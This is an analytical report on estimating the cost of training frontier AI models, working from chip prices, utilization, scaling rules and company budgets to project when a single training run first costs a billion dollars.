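SemiAnalysis based its price of $1.50 an hour for an Nvidia A100 in a large cluster on surveys of startups and larger companies. Microsoft charged $1.36 under a three-year contract, but Patel thought few customers wanted to commit that long to a chip from 2020. Stanford HAI's team, by contrast, used three-year rates. Utilization ranged from 40% for smaller models to 60% for larger ones, and Patel gives 60% as the upper limit for A100s.

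The number of tokens comes from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla. The study found that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many earlier models were larger and were trained on less text.

A dense model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 53% utilization, an A100 performs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so training takes 200 million chip-hours and costs $300 million. The $300 million is Patel's figure, and the 53% is inferred from it. The cost would be $400 million at 40% utilization and $267 million at 60%. The run would last 83 days on 100,000 A100s, in line with Patel's estimate of about three months. Patel estimated that the cluster would cost a few billion dollars, which the largest technology companies could afford.

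These costs assume cloud prices and a run in which nothing goes wrong. They leave out staff, data, software tools and recovery from failures. MosaicML, a company that trained models for customers, charged $450,000 for a 30-billion-parameter model and $2.5 million for one with 70 billion. Patel's method gives $326,000 and $1.75 million, so MosaicML's prices were about 40% higher, though they included many of the software tools.

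The method closely matched the reported chip-hours for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released six months later. Patel's price for training a 70-billion-parameter model implies 45% utilization. At that rate, training a model with Llama 2's parameter and token counts would take 1.66 million chip-hours, compared with the 1.72 million Meta reported.

### Why cost grows with the square of model size

A larger model needs more operations per token and, under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, more tokens. Training compute is therefore 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size quadruples the cost. The prices for the two smaller models fit this well. Going from 30 billion to 70 billion parameters should multiply the cost by 5.4. Patel's estimate increases by a factor of 5.4 and MosaicML's price by a factor of 5.6.

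With 10 trillion parameters, the cost rises a hundredfold, to $30 billion. Patel calculated that even a million A100s would need over two years to finish the run and would draw more power than a nuclear reactor generates. Finishing in three months would require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of servers. Patel concluded that the practical limit for dense models on the hardware of the time was between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

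The size at which a run costs $1 billion follows from the same rule:

1 trillion × √($1 billion / $300 million) = 1.8 trillion parameters

Such a model would train on about 37 trillion tokens and need 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would take 100,000 A100s nine months, or 333,000 of them 83 days. Because model size grows with the square root of compute, an error in the price has a limited effect on the size. If an A100 cost $1 an hour instead of $1.50, a billion dollars would train a model with 2.2 trillion parameters.

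The square law holds only if the number of tokens grows along with the model. A developer who trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on only 20 trillion tokens would pay $3 billion instead of $30 billion, but the same $3 billion could buy a better model.

### SemiAnalysis's costing of GPT-4

GPT-4 is about the size at which a dense model would cost a billion dollars to train. According to SemiAnalysis's July 2023 account, as The Decoder summarized it, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters but cost only about $63 million to train. It cost less mainly because it is a mixture of experts. The model contains 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through only two. The square law still applies, but to the parameters in use. GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens and 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP imply about 276 billion parameters per token. A dense model of the same total size,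 trained by the Chinchilla rule, would have needed 18 times as much compute.

In the leaked version of the costing, SemiAnalysis based its $63 million figure on about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at about $1 an hour each. Those inputs give $54 million to $60 million, so the published figure must include rounding or a slightly longer run. At the $1.50 an hour that Patel had used in January, the same run would cost $81 million to $90 million, a little above Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million. Utilization was only 32% to 36%, partly because failures kept forcing OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

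A year later, in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, SemiAnalysis (Patel and Nishball, 2024) kept the training compute and the 90 to 100 days but reduced the number of chips to about 20,000. That lowers the cost to $43 million to $48 million and raises the implied utilization to 40% to 44%. The lower cost is close to the amortized $40 million in Epoch AI's study, but only because SemiAnalysis assumed a low rent.

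The leaked costing also includes an estimate that about 8,192 H100s, a newer chip, could repeat GPT-4's training in 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per chip-hour. In this comparison, the H100 rents for twice as much as the A100 but needs about a fifth of the chip-hours.

### No date for a billion-dollar run

SemiAnalysis does not appear to have published a date for the first billion-dollar run. Patel and Wong came closest in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), where they predicted that several companies would train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion "over the next few years". They called training costs irrelevant because even hundreds of millions of dollars are trivial for these companies, and noted that Meta was spending over $16 billion a year on its virtual-reality "metaverse". They considered the cost of running models for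 users a much more serious obstacle.

The $100 billion is an acquisition cost. The amortized cost of a 100-day run on such a machine would be about $8.8 billion. If acquisition cost grows 2.5 times a year from GPT-4's $800 million, it reaches $100 billion in June 2028. The prediction therefore matches Epoch AI's trend if "the next few years" meant five, but it is too vague to count as a forecast of the first billion-dollar run.

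### What a 100,000-chip cluster could do

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis reported that several companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, were racing to build clusters of over 100,000 H100s to train their next models. One cluster was due to start operating by the end of the year. The servers alone for such a cluster would cost more than $4 billion, and it would need over 150 megawatts, more than any single data-center building could then supply.

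A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s takes 240 million chip-hours and costs $480 million at $2 an hour. Patel and Nishball estimated that such a run could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 28 times GPT-4's training compute. To reach a billion dollars, the run would have to last 208 days or use twice as many chips.

The amortized cost is nearly the same as the rental price. Adding a network at Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.23 raises the price of the cluster to $4.9 billion, and the cluster depreciates by about $430 million over the run. Electricity adds $34 million at Patel and Nishball's rate, bringing the total to $465 million. At $2 an hour, the owner makes almost no profit on a chip that costs $49,000 with its server and network, whereas the rental price is usually about double the amortized cost.

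Keeping that many chips busy is difficult. Patel and Nishball calculated that even if each network link ran for five years on average before failing, a new cluster would have its first failure within about 26 minutes. They gave 35% as the best utilization developers were achieving with 8-bit numbers, a format that doubles the H100's speed compared with 16-bit numbers.

A July 2024 calculation by another analyst shows how the same run can be priced at about $100 million or $1 billion, depending on whether the chips are rented or bought. Dario Amodei had said in an interview that current models cost about $100 million to train and that some in training were closer to $1 billion. At $40,000 per H100, including infrastructure, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. Renting those chips for 80 days at $2 an hour each costs only $96 million, and the rent would take 2.3 years to reach $1 billion. Amodei's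 $1 billion figure could therefore have been the price of a cluster.

If Amodei meant chip time instead, the run would have needed about 100,000 H100s for 200 days. The analyst doubted that any single cluster of that size existed yet, but pointed out that Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. A developer could have combined smaller clusters in the same way. The analyst at first overstated the H100's speed by a factor of two, then corrected it. The error affected the estimate of training compute but not the cost, which depends only on chip-hours.

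### Working from company spending

In 2023, one analyst proposed a much broader definition of what a frontier model costs:

cost = purchase price of the cluster + salaries, electricity and other running costs during development

By this definition, GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars, compared with about $60 million to rent the chips for the final training run. The analyst expected the next frontier models to cost about $1 billion each. About 80% of the total was hardware, 18% staff and 2% electricity.

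The main evidence was OpenAI's spending. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from company documents that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. These add up to about half a billion dollars, but they cover the whole company, which was also running GPT-3 for customers, launching the image generator DALL-E 2 and developing ChatGPT that year. Because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's cloud, most of the computing budget presumably paid for a year of chip time rather than a cluster that OpenAI would own. The budget therefore doesn't show that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars.

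Anthropic's fundraising provided the second piece of evidence. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors in 2023 that its planned model "Claude-Next" would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months. In the same presentation, Anthropic estimated that training would take about 10²⁵ FLOP. By Patel's method, that much compute costs about $27 million at 50% utilization. If both figures were right, the final training run would have been less than 3% of the spending.

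The analyst also cited AI companies' fundraising, including $10 billion for OpenAI in 2023 and about $1.5 billion for its competitor Inflection AI, and the growth of Nvidia's data-center sales to over $3.5 billion a quarter. These figures show that the companies could afford billion-dollar clusters, but they are little help in estimating the cost of any particular model.

The best support for the half-billion figure comes from a calculation the analyst offered only as a check. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s cost about $15,000 each, or $375 million in total. If chips make up 70% of the price of a cluster, the whole cluster cost $536 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million for the same cluster, mainly because they assume servers and networking cost as much as the chips, rather than about 40% as much.

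The estimate is thus mostly an acquisition cost. A cost of half a billion dollars in March 2023, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, would reach a billion in December 2023, three years earlier than in the projection that uses a factor of 2.4.

### Which costs belong to one model

One reader objected that it made no sense for a model to cost about seven times as much as the computing for its final run. The reader found two or three times plausible, but said seven would mean that 86% of the computing went to tests. The chips also remain useful after the run. If OpenAI bought 25,000 A100s for $375 million and used them for 18 months (six testing, three training and nine serving customers), GPT-4's development should account for half the price, about $188 million. The final run would account for a sixth, or $62.5 million, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's estimate.

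The analyst counted the whole cluster for several reasons. Depreciation is hard to calculate when the market is changing quickly, and the value of used chips depends on whether AI models are profitable. If they are not, the chips lose their value just when the owner most needs to sell them. Also, low rental prices are available only to customers who sign up for years, so a newcomer with $60 million could not have rented GPT-4's cluster for just three months.

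Another reader, who had managed large cloud budgets, thought the true cost was always well above the hardware's price spread over its useful life. A developer may have to repeat part of a run, cannot count on buying new chips if it sells the old ones, and will not have enough customers to fill a training cluster on the day training ends.

The two sides were answering different questions. The acquisition cost shows how much money a developer must raise before it can train a model, even if the chips later do other work. It is unsuitable for comparing models or adding up their costs, because it counts the full price of the same chips for every model trained on them.

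Later evidence suggests that the sevenfold ratio was more plausible than the reader thought, at least for a whole company. If the final run cost $63 million, it used 15% of OpenAI's 2022 budget for computing and data, within the range of 9.6% to 22.6% that Denain and Wu found for three companies in later years. They caution that these are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

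SemiAnalysis made its own case for including more costs in January 2025, when DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million unsettled investors. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They said quoting the $6 million was like treating the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars to train, and argued that Anthropic would not have had to raise billions if that were all it needed.

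The $1.6 billion is what the owners invested to be able to train models like DeepSeek-V3, not the cost of that model. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek shared about 50,000 chips with the hedge fund that created it, and that the chips were also used for trading and serving customers. The final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number, for 57 days. The $6 million is the cost of repeating a run that someone already knows will work, so both figures can be correct.

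### Turning components and budgets into dates

SemiAnalysis's method estimates what a training run of a given size would cost, but not when anyone will want a model of that size. To estimate a date, the table combines the method with the growth in training compute. It starts from GPT-4's 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and assumes compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the range Epoch AI published in 2024.

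| Chip and number format | Price per chip-hour | Utilization | Compute for $1 billion | Dense model size | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | $1.50 | 53% | 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 trillion | January to April 2025 |
| H100, 16-bit | $2 | 40% | 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 trillion | May to September 2025 |
| H100, 8-bit | $2 | 35% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 trillion | September 2025 to February 2026 |

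Switching from A100s to H100s with 8-bit numbers triples the computation a billion dollars buys and delays the projected date of the first billion-dollar run by 8 to 10 months. A trend fitted to past costs includes such improvements only at their average pace, so it cannot show the effect of a new chip. An analyst who knows which chips developers will use can estimate that effect by calculating the cost from its components.

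Analysts often lack that kind of knowledge. In early 2023, someone who knew only that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, and assumed it was dense, would have overestimated its cost about fifteenfold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, creates a similar problem. Denain and Wu assume utilization of only 5% to 20% for this stage, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. At 10%, each operation costs four times as much as in ordinary training at 40%. A trend in actual costs reflects such changes even if the analyst doesn't know about them, but only once enough of the affected models are in the data.

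An estimate from components can be fairly precise when the cluster is known. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, than about the training compute. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, and that each H100 rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. If the errors in these three figures are independent, the 90% range for the cost is about 0.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, compared with 0.3 to 4 times for Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

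Company budgets offer another way to estimate the date, without information about individual models. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for serving customers. The $5 billion is uncertain because it includes research costs that were reported as $1 billion spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. In 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research and training kept the same share of the budget as in 2024, and final runs stayed at 9.6% of that share, OpenAI's final runs cost about $1.2 billion in 2025 and $3.5 billion in 2026. If research and training fell to half of the budget, final runs cost about $800 million and $2.4 billion.

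Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Based on the range of shares that Denain and Wu found, its final runs that year would have cost $390 million to $930 million in total. If training spending grew fourfold in 2026, in line with the growth that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for all of Anthropic's computing, final runs would cost $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion in total.

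Each of these sums covers several models. If OpenAI's largest run took half of each year's total, it would have cost $400 million to $600 million in 2025 and $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion in 2026. Based on company spending, then, the first run to cost a billion dollars at cloud prices would come in 2026, or in 2025 if OpenAI put nearly all of that year's final-run spending into one model.

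## Cost estimates for later models, compared with the projections

GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, the most expensive models with a published estimate, cost about $390 million and $490 million to train. The 2.4-times projection gives $220 million and $300 million for their release months. Most of the gap arises because the estimates and the projection use different cost measures. Growth rates, projected values and conversions without a named source are the author's own calculations.

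### Published estimates since early 2024

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) extended its cloud-price estimates, again with Epoch AI's help, to three large models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, xAI's Grok-2 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. None cost as much as Gemini Ultra, which the report puts at $192 million. The series ends there because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on training costs.

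The estimates for 2025 models come from Epoch AI. It estimated 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, based on what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far the company had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the figure is very uncertain.

Grok 3's training cost can be roughly estimated in two ways. At 40% utilization, its training compute of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 246 million H100-hours, which coincidentally matches the figure for Grok 4, and would cost $490 million at $2 an hour. Carbon emissions suggest a lower cost. Stanford HAI gives 59,200 tons for Grok 3 and 72,816 for Grok 4. If emissions were proportional to chip-hours, Grok 3 used 200 million chip-hours, which would cost $400 million at the same rate. Only the ratio of the two emissions figures is useful here, because Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is twice Stanford HAI's.

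Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

| Model | Released | Estimator and method | Cost measure | Estimate | 2.4-times projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
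| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Stanford HAI, rental price lists | Cloud price | $41 million | $92 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Stanford HAI, rental price lists | Cloud price | $170 million | $130 million |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Stanford HAI, rental price lists | Cloud price | $107 million | $140 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Author, from compute and emissions | Cloud price | $400–490 million | $220 million |
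| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Epoch AI, from cluster size, duration and rent | Cloud price | $390 million (90% range $170–900 million) | $220 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Epoch AI, chip-hours at market rent | Cloud price | $490 million | $300 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Epoch AI, depreciation and electricity | Amortized | $490 million | $300 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Epoch AI, comparison of compute | None | Less than GPT-4.5 | $330 million |
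| Leading models of late 2026 | December 2026 | No estimate for a named model | None | None | Just over $1 billion |

Llama 3.1 405B looks expensive because Stanford HAI assumed a high rental price for chips. Its 2025 report says the model trained for about 90 days and drew 25.3 megawatts. Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4 imply 1.7 kilowatts per H100, including servers, network and cooling. On that basis, Meta used about 15,000 chips for a total of 32 million chip-hours, and Stanford HAI's $170 million estimate works out to $5.30 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI assumed for the 2025 models, the run would have cost $64 million.

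### GPT-4.5's $400 million, step by step

The figure of about $400 million that people often quote for GPT-4.5 goes back to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024. Epoch AI gave a low and a high value for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rent, intended as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Taking the geometric mean of each pair gives:

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $392 million

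Ordinary averages would give $480 million. The cost is $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.19 billion with all three at their high values. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the 90% range is narrower, at $170 million to $900 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 3% chance that the run cost more than $1 billion. Half of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips.

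Epoch AI's later article on GPT-5 is less consistent about GPT-4.5's cost. The main text uses about $200 million for its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A footnote puts Grok 4's cost at around $500 million and GPT-4.5's at probably slightly less. The $200 million seems to be a round number for illustration, so the detailed estimate is better to use.

The increase from GPT-4's $40 million to $392 million is roughly tenfold in just under two years, or 3.2 times a year. But the $40 million is an amortized cost and the $392 million is based on cloud prices, so part of the increase comes from the difference between owning chips and renting them. Stanford HAI estimates that GPT-4 cost $79 million at cloud prices, which would make the growth 2.3 times a year.

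Comparing amortized costs gives a similar answer. An H100 with its share of the server and network cost about $49,000 at SemiAnalysis's 2024 prices. Under the formula of Cottier and colleagues, the chips would have been losing value since early 2023, soon after they became available. Each would have been worth about $32,000 when training began, probably in May 2024. The hardware loses $214 million in value over 185 million chip-hours, and electricity adds about $26 million. The total of $240 million is 8% above the projection based on growth of 2.4 times a year, and implies growth of 2.5 times a year since GPT-4.

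### Why Grok 4 costs the same by both methods

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, whether calculated from cloud prices or as an amortized cost. The cloud estimate used a rate of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. The amortized estimate spread the chips' purchase price over their expected useful life and added the cost of electricity. For GPT-4, the cloud estimate was about twice the amortized one.

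One reason is that H100 rents had fallen to about what the chips cost their owners. The other seems to be a change in how Epoch AI handles depreciation. Electricity accounts for about $39 million of Grok 4's cost (310 gigawatt-hours at 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour), which leaves $451 million for hardware, or $1.83 per chip-hour. The 2024 formula produces that rate for a chip worth $50,000 at the start of training, about the price of a new H100 with its server and network. The 2024 study would first have reduced the chips' value to account for their age. With two years of depreciation before training, Grok 4's amortized cost falls to about $280 million, slightly below the 2.4-times projection.

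Comparing the published $490 million with GPT-4's $40 million therefore gives a growth rate that is too high, 2.9 times a year, even though both figures are called amortized. Pricing GPT-4's chips as if they were new would raise its cost to about $70 million. The table applies the same method to all three models.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | Growth a year | Grok 4 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
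| Cloud price, market rent | $79 million | $392 million | 2.3 | $490 million | 2.2 |
| Amortized, chips marked down for age | $40 million | $240 million | 2.5 | $280 million | 2.3 |
| Amortized, chips charged as new | $70 million | $360 million | 2.3 | $490 million | 2.3 |
| Cloud price, $5.30 per H100-hour | $79 million | $980 million | 3.6 | $1.3 billion | 3.4 |

The $5.30 in the last row is the rent implied by Stanford HAI's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It gives much faster growth because it is far above what large customers paid for H100s. GPT-4's rate of about $1.30 per A100-hour also came from a price list, but it was within the $1 to $1.50 that SemiAnalysis used for large clusters. The growth rates of 2.2 to 2.5 are more believable because list prices were fairly close to real rents for the A100 but not for the H100.

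### The growth rate that fits best

Later cost estimates fit the study's growth rate of 2.4 times a year better than Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, gives 2020 as the starting year for the 3.5-times rate. If costs had grown 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's cloud price of $79 million, GPT-4.5 would have cost $920 million, just above the top of its 90% range, and Grok 4 would have cost $1.4 billion.

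The cloud-price version of the 2024 projection, which starts at $78 million and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, was somewhat too high. It gives $470 million for GPT-4.5 and $660 million for Grok 4, while the cost estimates for those models are 17% and 25% lower, respectively.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only two models, released five months apart. Even if GPT-4's cost were known exactly, GPT-4.5's 90% range would be consistent with growth of 1.5 to 3.5 times a year. If the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the implied growth rate is between 1.6 and 3.0. These estimates make 3.5 unlikely, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 2.4 from 2.0 or 2.9, the ends of the study's interval.

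Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on chip prices. Stanford HAI reports that the largest runs in its data, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, drew more than 100 megawatts. Cottier and colleagues had estimated 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra and growth of 2.2 times a year, which gives 90 megawatts for February 2025. The power draw of the largest runs therefore grew about as fast as their 2024 study expected, or slightly faster.

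If the projection starts from Grok 4 instead, and costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, the first billion-dollar run comes around the start of May 2026 at cloud prices. Using Grok 4's amortized cost, which is $280 million after a markdown for age, moves the date to the end of December 2026, only six weeks later than the projection from GPT-4.

### Figures above a billion dollars

As of early December 2026, no published estimate appears to put the final training run of a named model above $1 billion, by either amortized or cloud-price cost. The highest estimate is $490 million, for Grok 4. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts a frontier run of an unnamed model at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026, but this is the starting assumption of a scenario. Broader measures of cost do exceed $1 billion. GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s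 would have cost $2 billion to $4.9 billion to buy, at $49,000 per chip. Developing the model may also have cost close to $1 billion. Applying the 2024 study's median factor of 2.2 for experiments and its range of staff shares to the run's amortized cost of $240 million gives $740 million to $1.0 billion.

*Sovereign by necessity* gives a lower figure for 2026. Citing a consultancy, it estimates that individual training programs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027. The 2.4-times projection for the last quarter of 2027, $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion, falls within that range. This agreement is weak support because the paper also cites Cottier and colleagues for its projection, and "training program" could include more than the final run.

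Executives have named larger sums without saying what they cover. Amodei said that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway in July 2024. Stanford HAI repeats this, but no published estimate matches it. The largest known models from that period, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, cost less than half as much to train at market rates for renting compute. Amodei may have meant the cost of the cluster, or of a model that its developer never released.

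Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, gave a still higher figure. Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* (roughly, "A closed AI model burns $5 billion and may be obsolete within months") quotes him as saying that training a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and that the developer has to earn $20 billion to $30 billion to recover this in the few months before a newer model replaces it. *Sovereign by necessity* gives the same $3 billion to $5 billion range for the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Patel may have been thinking of hardware purchases, but this is not clear from the article.

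### Final runs and total computing budgets

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run accounted for about 6% of that, and for 8% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI classed as research and development. The 8% share could be anywhere from 6% to 10%, depending on how the reported research costs are divided between years. The underlying figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

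GPT-4.5 also accounted for about four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final training runs that year. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, implies a training cost of only about $31 million. Customers could therefore have inferred little about the cost of the largest model from their bills for the most widely used one.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development computing in 2025, up from $5 billion, yet GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's final training run cost less than $392 million, it took under 4.4% of that budget. The earlier calculation from company budgets assumed that final runs would keep their 2024 share of spending, which implied that OpenAI would spend $800 million to $1.2 billion on them in 2025. OpenAI could have spent that much only if it also trained an unreleased model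 or did several other large runs, so a growing budget is weak evidence that the cost of the most expensive single run has risen.

Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Research and development took about 60% of its computing costs in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. At the same share, its research and development spending in that quarter would have been running at $24 billion a year. A billion-dollar final run would use about 4% of that, while Denain and Wu's lowest share for all of a company's final runs was 9.6%.

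Anthropic can therefore easily afford a billion-dollar run, and OpenAI has enough chips for one. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that its data centers had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent 208,000 H100s for 100 days, or 12% of that capacity. These calculations don't show that either company chose to spend that much on one model.

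The most reliable totals come from much smaller developers. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI found in those accounts that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half. Based on the shares of this spending that Denain and Wu found went to final training runs, all of MiniMax's final runs in that period cost about $32 million and all of Z.ai's about $23 million. These companies are too small to show when a run will cost a billion dollars.

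### Why newer models are harder to price

The leading developers now publish too little for outsiders to repeat the calculations that Cottier and colleagues made. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest models, and both methods of calculating training compute depend on those figures.

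One substitute is to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing them with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour per H100, that much compute would cost about $51 million, which agrees with Amodei's statement that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

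Inferring compute from benchmark scores became less reliable when developers found ways to raise scores with less compute. Until late 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimated that developers using these methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. An analyst who inferred a reasoning model's compute by comparing its scores with those of older models could therefore overestimate its training cost by up to a factor of ten.

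Post-training is also becoming a significant cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would cost as much as pre-training after eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. Chips do less useful work per hour during reinforcement learning, so a cost estimate that assumes ordinary utilization for all the compute will be too low.

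Many models also start from an earlier one, so their cost depends on whether the earlier model's training is included. For OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024, including o1 and an early version of o3, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. If the base was GPT-4o, at $31 million, the extra training cost $0.3 million to $9 million, for a total of $31 million to $40 million. Either figure is reasonable, but adding up the totals for several models built on GPT-4o would count its training more than once.

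A larger model can also generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger one's. If so, a cheap model's cost might include most of the cost of an expensive model that the developer never released. Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers make such statements.

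The most expensive model is no longer reliably the best or the best known, so an analyst who follows only the leading products could miss the run that sets the cost record. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

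These gaps already affect the data. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg found that the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. At face value, that is growth of only 2.0 times a year, which puts the record at about $400 million when the 2.4-times projection gives $750 million. But the newest model with an amortized cost in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4, from a year earlier. The apparent slowdown may be real, or it may appear only because nobody has estimated the cost of the models released since.
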